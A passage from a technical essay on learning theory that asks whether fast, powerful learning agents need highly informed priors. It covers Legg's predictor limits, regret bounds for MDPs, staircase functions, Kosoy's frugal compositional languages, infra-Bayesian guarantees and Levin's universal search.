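Under this assumption, a fast algorithm needs hardly any more data than one with unlimited computing power. To bring the error in its probabilities below ε on all but a fraction δ of the steps, it needs about s/(ε²δ) steps. For a program of 10,000 bits, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, that is about ten million steps, up to a constant factor. Goldberg and colleagues derive the same figure for Solomonoff's original method, which has unlimited computing power. However, the fast algorithm's running time grows very quickly as δ shrinks. In a later version of the theorem, the algorithm avoids this problem but needs much more data.

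If cryptography is secure, no one can build this algorithm. But the algorithm shows that a fast universal learner would need only a fast way to recognise which strings have short, fast descriptions, and no facts about its particular world.

### Trading length for speed

The hardness results so far all depend on unproven assumptions. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) prove a limit without such assumptions in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*. Their proof builds on the earlier point that every computable predictor is always wrong on some sequence barely more complex than the predictor itself. If a predictor eventually learns every sequence with a description of up to n bits, then the shortest description of the sequence it always gets wrong must be longer than n bits, so the predictor must be at least about n bits long.

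Legg and colleagues conclude that only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors. The extra bits need not describe the world, so this result supports informed priors less than it seems to. Legg had earlier constructed a predictor that reaches the limit with only one large piece of built-in information, the number of programs of up to n bits that go on producing output forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until that many have produced the next symbol, and then follows one that fits the data so far. The number determines when the predictor stops waiting, and contains no information about physics, language or other agents.

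If programs have a time limit, the predictor does not need this number, because it knows when to give up on a program. It can then be very short, but it still has to run about 2^n programs. Legg and colleagues note that their theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time. If complexity is the length of a program plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes per symbol, the theorem becomes

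length of the predictor + log₂(steps per prediction) ≥ n − c,

where n is now the complexity, in this sense, of the hardest sequences that the predictor has to learn, and c is a constant. For n = 1,000, a predictor of 200 bits needs at least about 2^800 steps for each prediction, while one that takes a billion steps must be about 970 bits long. If n is a million, a predictor as fast as that must be almost a million bits long.

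Even a longer predictor may not learn every simple sequence. Cryptographers usually assume that pseudorandom functions are secure even against attackers with large built-in tables. If they are right, a fast learner with a million bits of built-in knowledge still fails to predict the function's outputs for nearly all keys once the keys are long enough. The inequality gives a minimum length for a fast predictor that learns every simple sequence, but such a predictor probably does not exist at any practical length.

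Legg and colleagues also show that, beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which the earlier theorem rules out. They estimate that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable systems of axioms, and expect that work on very general predictors will eventually have to become mainly experimental. A strong feasibility result for a narrower class of environments does not face this obstacle.

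### What the missing assumption might look like

If one-way functions exist, a fast learner needs more than a preference for short descriptions, even if it considers only fast programs. It has to assume something that excludes environments like the one with the secret key, or accept that it will fail in them.

A learner may lose little by failing to predict some things. The world is full of encrypted messages, and people manage without predicting them. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can succeed at one task while much of its environment stays unpredictable. In the paper's setting, a process produces a series of cases, such as daily weather readings, and the learner has to label each one. The process can be anything that a fast program could generate, but the correct labels follow a fixed rule from a sufficiently simple class. A single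 algorithm learns the labels under every such process, provided that it can find rules that fit the data. It generates many artificial histories and uses them to prepare for the cases it might meet. The algorithm does not have to predict how a particular history will continue, which can be infeasible if one-way functions exist.

Even so, the class of rules has to be simple, and the algorithm slows down quickly as the class gets richer. The hardness results do not determine how long a description of the right class must be. For parity without errors, it was enough to know that the rules are linear. For a pseudorandom function, the learner needs the key, and each new function requires another 128 bits. An uninformed prior could be enough if the parts of the real world that matter to an agent share a few general properties, as parity rules do. If each part instead requires separate information,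 as each pseudorandom function requires its own key, the agent needs a long prior or someone to supply that information.

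## Which simple assumptions are known to make fast learning possible?

Theorists have found several general properties that let a fast learner succeed without many facts about its particular world. The most thoroughly studied of these is having few states.

### Few states

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment that is always in one of a fixed set of states. The agent sees the state and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the reward and the odds of each possible next state. In 2010, Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published UCRL2, an algorithm that learns to act in any MDP with a known set of states and no traps. It counts what has followed each action in each state and works out which environments are still consistent with those counts. It then picks the one in which it could earn the most reward and acts as if that were the real environment. It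 either earns that reward or collects data that rules that environment out.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the diameter, the longest average time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route. The bound grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in S and A.

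Since regret can never exceed T, the bound is informative only once it falls below T. Suppose a machine has k on/off switches and a separate button to flip each one, and the reward depends on the setting of all the switches together. This machine has 2^k states, k actions and a diameter of k. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Switches | States | Pairs of state and button | Steps until the bound is informative |
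|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 430 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 42 trillion |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 32 billion | 2.4 × 10^27 |

At a billion steps per second, the number of steps in the last row would take about 75 billion years. The bound is very loose, since a learner that knew the small machine had no randomness could try all 64 pairs in a few hundred steps. But a better proof would not make the machine with 30 switches quick to learn. If any setting might have the highest reward, a learner has to visit about a billion settings to find it. Jaksch and his co-authors also proved that, for every learner, there is some MDP of the given size in which its regret is at least a constant times √(DSAT).

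Thirty yes-or-no facts are too few to describe even a kitchen, so this assumption is far from true in the real world. The agent must also see which state it is in. The terminal with a 20-bit password needs only 40 states, which track how many bits the agent has entered and whether they are all correct so far. An agent that saw these states would find the password after at most 20 wrong bits, instead of guessing the whole password at once.

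### Linear environments

Learners can cope with any number of states if a few features determine how the environment behaves. In 2020, Chi Jin and co-authors studied linear MDPs, where the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of d known features of the current state and action. For example, an online shop may have billions of possible situations, but each new one might be drawn from one of 30 fixed pools. The 30 features are then the probabilities of drawing from each pool, given the current situation and the shop's action.

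The algorithm runs in polynomial time and has a regret of about √(d³H³T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps in each episode before the environment resets, and T is the total number of steps. With 30 features and ten steps per episode, the bound becomes informative after roughly 27 million steps, regardless of the number of states.

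Assuming only that the long-term values of states and actions are weighted sums of the features is not enough, because Kane's hardness result then applies and no fast algorithm can succeed in general. Linear MDPs avoid this problem by restricting the dynamics, but the restriction is severe. The machine with 30 switches does not satisfy it with 30 features, because each setting leads to a different next setting and the machine would need about a billion pools.

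Someone also has to supply the features, which could contain a lot of knowledge about the world. Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi (2023) showed in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* that the designer can supply less of this knowledge. The designer can list a very large number of candidate features, as long as the list includes the few that matter. A polynomial-time algorithm then learns to act well without being told which ones matter, and the number of interactions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

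*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names three shortcomings of the priors then known to allow fast learning, including those for MDPs with few states or linear features. These priors exclude traps, usually don't favor simple hypotheses, and aren't rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.

### Staircases

Noisy parity gives a learner no sign that it is getting closer to the right rule. Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors (2021), in *The Staircase Property*, showed that neural networks can learn complicated rules quickly when such signs exist. Write each input bit as +1 or −1, so that a parity rule becomes a product of inputs. A staircase function adds up a series of products, each with one more input than the last:

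f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

Suppose there are 100 random inputs and the learner does not know which of them play the parts of x₁ to x₁₀. It can find them one at a time:

1. It measures how strongly each of the 100 inputs correlates with the output. Only x₁ does.
2. It multiplies x₁ by each of the other 99 inputs and measures the correlations again. Only the product with x₂ correlates with the output.
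3. It multiplies x₁x₂ by each of the remaining 98 inputs, and continues in this way up to x₁₀.

Finding the ten inputs one at a time takes 955 measurements. If the output were the last product alone, a learner relying on correlations would find nothing in the first nine steps and would have to test about 17 trillion sets of ten inputs. Each correlation is an average over many examples, so random errors in the outputs only mean that the learner needs more examples.

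Abbe and his co-authors proved that a suitable deep network, trained layer by layer with a variant of gradient descent, learns staircase functions in polynomial time. The network builds each product from the ones it has already found. In 2023, Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz proposed a measure of how far a function is from a staircase, called its leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjectured that for functions that depend on only a few of n inputs, training time grows roughly as n² if the leap is 1 or 2, and as n to the power of the leap if it is larger. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 steps for a leap of 1 and ten billion for a leap of 5. They proved a version of the conjecture only for certain functions of normally distributed inputs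 and a modified training procedure.

The staircase assumption is very general because it doesn't specify which inputs matter. But the theorems apply to inputs that are independent and random, while the pixels of a photograph and the words of a sentence depend heavily on one another. The theorems also cover only prediction from examples, not exploration or planning.

### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators study a broader property called compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it combines simpler functions that each depend on only a few inputs. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two.

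In 2017, Poggio and co-authors calculated how large a network must be to approximate such a function. If the function has a bounded slope and the error may be at most 0.1, the general bound for a network with one hidden layer is about 10^8 units. A deep network with the same tree structure needs about 700, because each of its seven parts handles only two inputs. Both figures leave out constant factors. The difference between the two grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

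This explains how a network of reasonable size can represent a complicated function, but not how training finds it. Poggio and Maia Fraser argue in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (2024) that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. That includes the pseudorandom function with a secret key, since a small circuit computes it from simple steps. So if one-way functions exist, compositional sparsity is not enough for fast learning. In a staircase, the intermediate results leave traces in the output that a learner can detect, while the pseudorandom function hides them.

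### Frugal compositional languages

An agent needs to plan as well as have a good model of its world. Even if it knew every rule of an environment with 2^100 states, it could not compare the states one by one. Kosoy suggested in 2018 that hierarchies in time, space and information bridge part of the gap between weak and strong feasibility. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops this into a search for a "frugal" compositional language, which describes large environments by combining small parts.

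Ordinary programming languages are also compositional, but a short program can run for an extremely long time or never stop. Kosoy thinks a time limit works badly because it is unrelated to how a program's parts fit together. In a frugal language, the ways of combining parts would themselves keep planning and learning fast. Such a language would supply the hypotheses for Kosoy's frugal universal prior.

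Her most concrete candidate is the language of compositional polytope-MDPs. It starts from small MDPs without traps and has two ways of combining them.

- One operation places independent processes side by side. Thirty devices with two states each have about a billion joint states, but if the total reward is a weighted sum of the devices' rewards, the agent can plan for each device separately. A reward for one exact combination, like a password, does not split up in this way.
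- The other operation nests a fast process inside each state of a slow one. While the slow process stays in one state, the fast one runs through many steps, and the frequencies of the agent's choices there act as a single action in the slow process. Kosoy's example is a trip to Paris. Someone deciding whether to book a flight does not need to plan the finger movements for typing on the airline's website.

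According to Kosoy, an agent that knows the description of such an environment can find the best policy in time polynomial in the description's length, if the rewards meet suitable conditions. This could be exponentially faster than planning state by state. But this result is about planning. The *Agenda* lists regret bounds for learning these environments as future work, first with unlimited computing power and then with efficient algorithms.

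Her other candidates are less developed. String machines build automata from diagrams, and researchers can limit what the diagrams express, but they do not yet know which limits make learning feasible. Infra-Bayesian logic combines logic with sets of probability distributions, and technical difficulties had left the meaning of its formulas partly undefined. In a later comment on the *Agenda*, Kosoy described the search for a frugal language as "still very much open". In *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, the UK government's AI Security Institute also treats the problem as unsolved and asks for a language with a preference for simplicity in which planning and regret both take polynomial time in the description length.

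### Sequences with repeated parts

The first substantial learning result in this direction, from Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), is about predicting sequences that have short straight-line programs. A straight-line program is a list of definitions, each of which is either a single symbol or two earlier definitions joined together. Each line can double the length of the string, so about 30 lines are enough to write one symbol a billion times.

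A short straight-line program generates the sequence of one head, two tails, four heads and so on, which the learner with Laplace's rule never learned. Some lines produce the runs by doubling, and others join them. About 90 lines describe the first billion flips.

Kosoy's algorithm builds on LZ77, the compression method behind zip files, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. If the shortest straight-line program for a sequence of n symbols has m lines, the algorithm makes at most m log₂ n mistakes, up to a constant factor. For the billion flips, this bound is about 2,700. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its memory grows only with m log n. An earlier predictor, by Meir Feder and co-authors in 1992, uses a related compression method but has a much weaker guarantee. Kosoy notes that the earlier predictor's regret bound for highly compressible sequences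 is about n/√(log n), which is 180 million for a billion symbols, again up to a constant factor.

This result comes closer to Solomonoff's bound than the results on MDPs do. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with m, and the learner does better on simpler ones. It assumes only that large patterns consist of repeated smaller ones, and it needs no information about the subject of the sequence. The pseudorandom function does not contradict the result. An ordinary program for its outputs is short, but the outputs contain hardly any long repeats, so their shortest straight-line program is very long.

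The main limitation is that the sequences must be deterministic. If a tenth of the flips were randomly wrong, no short straight-line program would produce the sequence, and the bound would be useless. Kosoy calls the deterministic setting a toy model and expects any decent predictor of text to need a theory of random processes. She plans to extend the work to such processes and to agents that act. For now, a fast learner has a proven guarantee for a rich class of hierarchical sequences, but not yet for a rich class of environments.

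### Partly described environments

All these learners need a hypothesis that describes the environment completely, except for chance, and a real agent is unlikely to have one. The infra-Bayesian branch of Kosoy's programme therefore uses hypotheses that describe only some regularities. Each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions for what happens next, and the agent prepares for the worst one. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis.

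Kosoy proved that a learner can achieve low regret on any class of such hypotheses with finitely many states and no traps. But in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi later called the general guarantees "pretty weak", because a learner can have low regret and still behave foolishly.

A version of his argument with made-up numbers shows why. An agent loses 1 point for touching a stove and 3 points for a rainy day. Each of its hypotheses sets limits on the daily chance of rain, and these limits never change. The agent touches the stove every day for as long as rainy and dry days strictly alternate, and otherwise avoids it. In a place where it really does rain every other day, it therefore keeps touching the stove forever. Yet its regret is low under every hypothesis. If a hypothesis lets an adversary make rain certain, the worst case is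 rain every day, which loses the agent 3 points a day, while touching the stove in alternating weather loses it only 2.5 on average. If a hypothesis doesn't allow this, the strict alternation soon breaks down, so the agent soon stops touching the stove.

More detailed hypotheses can rule out such failures. Suppose the agent instead touches the stove for as long as it rains on exactly those days whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, which is about 61% of days. Under the hypothesis that it never rains on days divisible by 4 or 9, rain is still possible on 67% of days. An adversary bound by this hypothesis can make an agent that avoids the stove lose at most 2 points a day, but it can make the foolish agent lose about 2.8 by producing the 61% pattern. The foolish agent's regret is then high, so a learner with low regret on a class that includes this hypothesis cannot behave this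 way.

Neither hypothesis has to describe the weather exactly, which is an advantage over classical learning theory. However, Matolcsi concluded that an agent would probably still need a "very broad hypothesis class of very detailed laws", and he did not know how broad. An agent could specify a broad class with a short description if the laws came from a suitable language, but nobody has shown that an agent could learn such a class quickly.

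Later work has made the guarantees more precise. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies bandits, environments in which each round is separate, like a pull on a slot machine. It proves that regret over T rounds can be kept to about √T for a large class of partly described bandits, but it gives no efficient algorithm. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Alexander Appel and Kosoy, extends the theory to a much wider range of problems, including MDPs with few states, but does not address computational efficiency. One of its examples is a hypothesis that recommends one action in each state and makes no predictions about the other actions.

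*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm. Its setting resembles a factory where a manager sets some dials each day and then sees the output and the waste. One hypothesis is that output and waste add up, on average, to a certain weighted sum of the dial settings, but anything may determine how that total is split between them. The manager's reward is a known weighted sum of the dial settings, the output and the waste. The manager has to learn the equation that relates the dSettings to the total, and find the settings with the best worst-case reward.

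Kosoy and Pathak explain the idea with a simpler, slower learner. It keeps a region of average outcomes known to be possible, and chooses the settings with the best worst-case outcome in this region. It uses these settings for n rounds and averages the results, which reduces the random error to about 1/√n. If the average lies outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Only about log n enlargements are needed, and the total regret over T rounds is about n + T/√n, up to constants and logarithms. For a million rounds in blocks of 10,000, the regret is about 20,000. The full algorithm reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000 in this example, and runs in polynomial time. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

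The efficient case is narrow because the equations must be linear, the possible settings and outcomes must each form a ball, and the equations must satisfy a further geometric condition. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard. The rounds are also separate, so no action changes the agent's later situation, and the agent never has to plan ahead.

The newer results make learning faster, but Matolcsi's objection still applies because they measure regret the same way. If the right hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.3 and the best action would earn 0.9, a learner that averages 0.3 has no regret.

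## Do simple assumptions amount to an uninformed prior?

The fast learners in the results so far rely on assumptions that can be stated in a line or two, such as that an environment has few states or that its large patterns consist of repeated smaller ones. Theorists state these assumptions as conditions on the environment, and most of the algorithms never compute a prior. Kosoy nevertheless regards a simple assumption and an uninformed prior as two descriptions of the same thing. The idea is informal, but the argument for it can be reconstructed as the claim that every simple assumption gives a short prior and vice versa.

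In Kosoy's terms, the two sides are frequentist guarantees and Bayes-optimality. A frequentist guarantee is a guarantee of low regret in every environment that satisfies an assumption. A Bayes-optimal agent earns the highest possible average reward across environments weighted by a prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for both, because a good average over many possible universes does not explain why an agent should do well in the only universe that exists.

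### From a simple assumption to a short prior

Suppose a learner has regret of at most R in every environment that satisfies some assumption. We can turn the assumption into a prior by weighting those environments with a simple rule, such as equal weights if there are finitely many, or weights proportional to 2^−K if there are infinitely many. This prior takes only a line or two more to describe than the assumption.

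The learner's average regret under this prior is also at most R, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. Regret is never negative, so even the Bayes-optimal agent for this prior can outperform the learner by at most R on average. The learner therefore performs nearly as well as an agent with the prior and unlimited computing power, even if the learner stores no weights.

For parity rules without errors, Gaussian elimination makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weights on all 2^100 rules, even though elimination keeps a list of equations and no probabilities. The Bayesian learner is certain of the answer whenever the new input is a sum of earlier ones, and otherwise its remaining rules split evenly between the two answers. Both learners make 50 mistakes on average before they identify the rule. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* counts an agent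 as having learned a fact once it acts optimally given that fact, and by this standard the two have learned the same facts at every step.

Assumptions that describe only part of the environment are harder to convert into a prior. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy discusses a learner that knows something about the even-numbered bits of a sequence and nothing about the odd ones. A prior has to give probabilities for the odd bits too. The learner might treat them as fair coin flips, but if one-third of them are 1s, the prior does not match the environment and the usual Bayesian guarantees no longer apply.

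An example with made-up numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the even bits are 1 with probability 0.6 and the odd bits with probability 1/3. The learner has two hypotheses:

- Hypothesis A has the right probability for the even bits and treats the odd bits as fair coin flips.
- Hypothesis B treats the even bits as fair coin flips and happens to have the right probability for the odd bits.

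For each pair of bits, A's log loss is about 0.03 bits lower than that of pure coin flips, and B's is about 0.08 bits lower. After 1,000 pairs, the learner typically favours B by a factor of about 2^53. If its reward depends only on the even bits, the irrelevant odd bits have led it to reject the hypothesis it needed.

There are two ways to repair the conversion. One is to put the weights on partial hypotheses of the infra-Bayesian kind, which leave the odd bits unspecified. A prior over such hypotheses can be as short as an ordinary one, and the *Agenda* allows for this when it asks for a frugal universal prior. The other is to use Solomonoff's prior, which contains hypotheses for many ways the odd bits might behave. The *Agenda* cites a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on a version of Solomonoff's method. If some of the bits follow a computable rule, the method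 learns to predict them even when no program could produce the whole sequence. The theorem covers only bits that the rule determines exactly, and they left random bits as an open problem. The method also requires unlimited computing power.

### From a short prior to a simple assumption

The other half of the argument starts with a short prior P and a learner with low average regret under P. The matching assumption is that the real world is typical of P.

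Low average regret guarantees little about regret in any particular world. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, AIXI's average regret is at most about 1% of the maximum, because nearly all the weight is on the world where disobedience leads to Hell, and AIXI does as well as possible there. The remaining 1% covers all the harmless worlds, and in some of these AIXI's regret is close to the maximum.

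"Typical" therefore needs an exact definition, which description length can supply. A code based on P gives an environment e a codeword of about log₂(1/P(e)) bits. The environment is typical if no description of it, written for someone who already has P, is much shorter than that codeword. We can measure how atypical e is by how many bits shorter its shortest description is than its codeword.

The parity rule on positions 2, 5 and 9 illustrates the measure. A prior with equal weight on all truth tables for 10 input bits gives the rule a codeword of 1,024 bits, but a program of about 100 bits computes it. The rule is therefore atypical of that prior by about 924 bits, which is why a learner with this prior never discovers it. A prior with equal weight on all parity rules gives it a codeword of 10 bits, and hardly any description is shorter, so the rule is typical of that prior.

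Whatever the prior, environments that are atypical by more than 20 bits have a total weight of less than one in a million, for the same reason that very few strings of coin flips have a program much shorter than themselves. The assumption that the world is atypical by at most 20 bits is also short, since stating it takes only one more line than stating P.

We still need to show that the learner does well in every typical world. Suppose the environments where it fails have a total weight of 2^−k, and someone who has P can describe the set of them in s bits. That person can then describe any one of these environments by describing the set and giving a codeword within it. This codeword is about k bits shorter than the environment's codeword under P, so every failure is atypical by at least about k − s bits. The learner's program and the level of regret that counts as failure are enough to describe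 the set, so s is roughly the length of the program. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the failures must have a total weight below about 2^−1020 for a 20-bit limit on atypicality to exclude them all.

This is a far stricter condition than a low average. Elimination satisfies it for parity rules because it never fails, but a learner that fails in one world in a thousand does not. We could instead assume that the real world is not one where the learner fails. That assumption is also short, but it amounts to assuming that the learner works. Any algorithm can be given a guarantee this way, so the guarantee is no reason to trust the algorithm. We can't use description length to distinguish such an assumption from one supported by independent evidence.

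Every computable environment is typical under Solomonoff's prior, because the prior's codeword for each environment is about as long as the environment's shortest description. Under the time-bounded version, every environment that a fast program can generate is typical, including the one with the secret key. A prior can therefore be very short and still give an assumption that rules out nothing. If one-way functions exist, no fast learner does well in every world that satisfies this assumption. Hirahara and Nanashima obtain fast learning under a time-bounded universal prior, but their assumption is about computation, not the environment.

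A learner with a short prior may also face an infeasible amount of planning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that once traps are possible, even approximating Bayes-optimal behaviour is NP-hard. This holds for a prior that could fit on a page, made up of a small number of deterministic hypotheses with few states each.

### What would follow from a strong feasibility result

Agents with unlimited computing power often don't need informed priors. The commenter who debated the two buttons with Kosoy in 2018 observed that such an agent could start out knowing physics if physics is simple enough. The commenter saw no similar argument for agents with limited computing power, but a strong feasibility result would supply one.

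Suppose someone proves that a fast algorithm has low regret under an assumption a few thousand bits long, and suppose the real world satisfies that assumption. The algorithm would then perform nearly as well as a Bayesian agent with a prior of a few thousand bits, so powerful learning wouldn't require a highly informed prior, at least given as much experience as the theorem requires.

The absence of a theorem is much weaker evidence. A fast learner with a short prior might work well in the real world even though nobody can prove it, or nobody has found the right assumption to prove it from. Legg showed that such gaps between truth and proof are unavoidable for very general predictors. The equivalence is therefore between priors and assumptions that are in fact sufficient, whether or not a proof exists.

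The real world is also unlikely to satisfy any short assumption exactly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers regret bounds with an extra term for this case, proportional to the running time and to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. A slightly wrong assumption therefore loses the agent a little reward at every step. Andrea Zanette and co-authors proved a bound of this kind for learners that estimate the values of actions without modelling the environment. A strong feasibility result for the real world would probably need a similar term.

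An informed prior can save a lot of time even when the learner doesn't need one. The *Agenda* cites a bound by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy on total regret in bandit problems. It grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which is the average number of bits the learner is still missing. If an informed prior reduces the missing information from 10,000 bits to 100, the bound falls by a factor of ten. Since the bound also grows with the square root of time, the uninformed learner needs 100 times as many rounds to get the same bound on average regret. Whether this matters depends on how easily the learner can get more rounds.

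### From a short assumption to a short algorithm

Another question in Kosoy's programme is whether a powerful AI algorithm can be short. A strong feasibility result seems to guarantee that it can. A program can go through all possible proofs in order of length until it finds a proof that some algorithm is fast and has low regret under the assumption, and then run that algorithm. The program needs to contain only the assumption, the axioms of mathematics and the search procedure, so it is short whenever the assumption is short.

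But the program may take an absurdly long time to start. There are about 2^10,000 candidate proofs of 10,000 bits, and a real proof about a sophisticated learner would probably be longer. The fast algorithm the search finds may be millions of bits long. Its description length K is small because K ignores running time, but nobody could obtain the algorithm from its short description.

Levin's universal search, which dates from 1973, has the same weakness in a form that is easier to measure. It applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and it proceeds in rounds:

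1. In round i, the search runs every program of up to i bits.
2. It gives a program of l bits 2^(i − l) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time.
3. It checks every output and stops at the first correct solution. If there is none, it goes on to round i + 1.

If no program in the language is the beginning of another, a round takes at most 2^i steps in total. Suppose some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps. The search reaches it in the first round that gives it t steps, and all the rounds up to and including that one take less than 4 × t × 2^l steps. The search fits on a page, so a page of code can replace any algorithm for such a problem, but it takes about 2^l times as long to run.

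The table assumes that the right program would take one second on its own, and leaves out the factor of 4.

| Length of the program | The same length in text | Slowdown | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | About 4 characters | 1.1 × 10^9 | 34 years |
| 136 bits | 17 characters | 8.7 × 10^40 | 2.8 × 10^33 years |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 1.1 × 10^301 | 3.4 × 10^293 years |

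A slowdown of 2^136 is close to the largest amount of computation anyone has proposed as relevant to AI. In her 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems together performed about 10^41 operations over the course of evolution. If testing a program took only one operation, a blind search using that much computation could find a program of about 136 bits. But a fair test of an intelligent agent takes much longer. Cotra estimated that one human brain performs about 10^24 operations from birth to adulthood. If each test took that many operations, the search could run about 10^17 tests, enough to find a program of 56 bits, or seven characters.

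Designers can shorten the search by supplying part of the program. Each bit they supply halves the time, so if they write 970 bits of the 1,000-bit program, finding the other 30 takes 34 years. This is the trade-off between the length of an initial algorithm and the time it takes to become useful.

The trade-off is less severe when partial solutions help. If a 1,000-bit program can grow in 100 stages of 10 bits, and each stage brings a visible improvement, a search needs at most about 1,000 tests per stage and 100,000 in total. Staircase functions are fast to learn for the same reason. Evolution also keeps partial successes, so it can find programs longer than the 136-bit limit on blind search. That limit is a reason to think that any longer program evolution did find had useful intermediate versions.

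### Long algorithms that contain no facts about the world

A fast algorithm can be long even when its prior is short. Suppose an environment splits the first two million binary digits of pi into a thousand numbers of 2,000 digits each. Each day it gives the agent one of these numbers and rewards the agent for returning the correct prime factors. It never reveals an answer. A program of a few thousand bits could run this environment, because computing pi and checking prime factors are both fast. A prior that assumes the world is exactly this environment is therefore short.

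An agent with a table of the answers, about two million bits long, gets every reward. Without the table, the agent has to factor the numbers, and no known method can do that for most numbers of this size on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. If no fast method exists, a fast agent needs a long program even though its prior is as simple as possible.

This is a serious objection to the step from simple assumptions to short algorithms, but it doesn't affect the equivalence between assumptions and priors. The table adds no information about the world to the assumption, because an agent with enough time could compute the table from the assumption without observing anything. Legg's number of programs that run forever was the same kind of built-in information. A long initial algorithm can therefore contain knowledge of the world, or results that would take too long to recompute, and we can't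 tell which from its length alone.

An agent might also do some of this computation itself after it starts. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes "metacognitive agents", which can run programs of their choice and observe the outputs, as well as act in the outside world. They would learn about computations the way they learn about anything else, and could use what they find to improve their own learning algorithms. Kosoy considers it reasonable to assume that running most programs does no irreversible harm, so an agent could explore computations more freely than the outside world. It could start as a short program and build up a store of methods and results.

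Such an agent must still start out competent enough to choose useful programs to run. Otherwise it has to wait as long as Levin's search does. Kosoy lists metacognitive agents as a research direction but has no theorem about how quickly they would improve.

### Short assumptions that are hard to find

Someone also has to discover the right assumption, which can be hard even if it is short. There are about 2^1000 possible statements of 1,000 bits. In 2002, for example, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a six-step algorithm that decides whether a number is prime. It was the first proven to do so in polynomial time without random choices or unproven assumptions, and it came after mathematicians had studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years.

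The search for a frugal universal prior could be similar. The right compositional language might take only a page to define, yet researchers might not find it for decades. Until then, they might find it easier to build a powerful agent by giving it a great deal of knowledge. They would then need highly informed priors in practice, even though powerful agents would not require them in principle.

This objection does not refute Kosoy's claim, which is about the principle. But it weakens any argument that engineers or evolution will use a short assumption because one exists. A short algorithm that is hard to find may appear later than a long one that can be built in stages.

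### The choice of language

All these comparisons depend on the choice of programming language. A language could have a one-symbol command that prints a trained neural network with a trillion parameters. In that language, the network could be described in a few bits, so by this measure it would be an uninformed prior, even though it is a highly informed one.

Description lengths in two ordinary languages differ by about the length of a small interpreter, and those few thousand bits are negligible here. The language with the special command gets its short descriptions from an interpreter that contains the whole network, so the knowledge is still there, in the interpreter. The equivalence holds only if the reference language has no facts about the world built into it. No theorem defines which languages qualify, but this matters less here than it did for AIXI.

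The choice of what to describe can make a bigger difference. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contrasts the equations of physics, which scientists call simple, with equations for the colour at each point on a person's retina, which would be extremely complicated. An assumption about particles and fields may be short, but a learning agent has to predict its own observations.

An agent with unlimited computing power could use a fairly short description of its observations, consisting of the laws of physics, the initial conditions, and enough bits to locate its sensors. But predicting what it sees next would require simulating a universe, so this description is useless to a fast learner. A description that gives quick predictions has to include surfaces, shadows and other people, and may be much longer. The simplicity of physics is therefore poor evidence that a usable prior can be short.

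### Polynomial bounds and fixed budgets

The standard definition of a fast algorithm, one that runs in polynomial time, creates a further difficulty because it limits how running time grows with problem size but ignores constant factors. The slowdown in Levin's search is a constant factor, since 2^l does not depend on problem size. If a polynomial-time algorithm of a billion bits solves some problem with easily checked answers, then Levin's search, which is a page of code, also solves it in polynomial time, though it is slower by a factor of 2^1,000,000,000.

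Built-in knowledge drops out of an asymptotic theorem in the same way, because any fixed prior has a fixed description length. Even a billion bits of facts about the world count as one more constant. Under these definitions, a short algorithm exists almost automatically, and the question of whether powerful agents need informed priors has no content.

The essay *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more generally that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mostly concern how fully general methods behave in the limit. An NP-hardness theorem excludes a fast method that solves every instance of a problem, but the instances that matter may all be easy. Likewise, a polynomial-time learner can be useless in practice. Kosoy makes a related criticism of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved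 or refuted them. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, and she expects the learning process it assumes to be astronomically inefficient.

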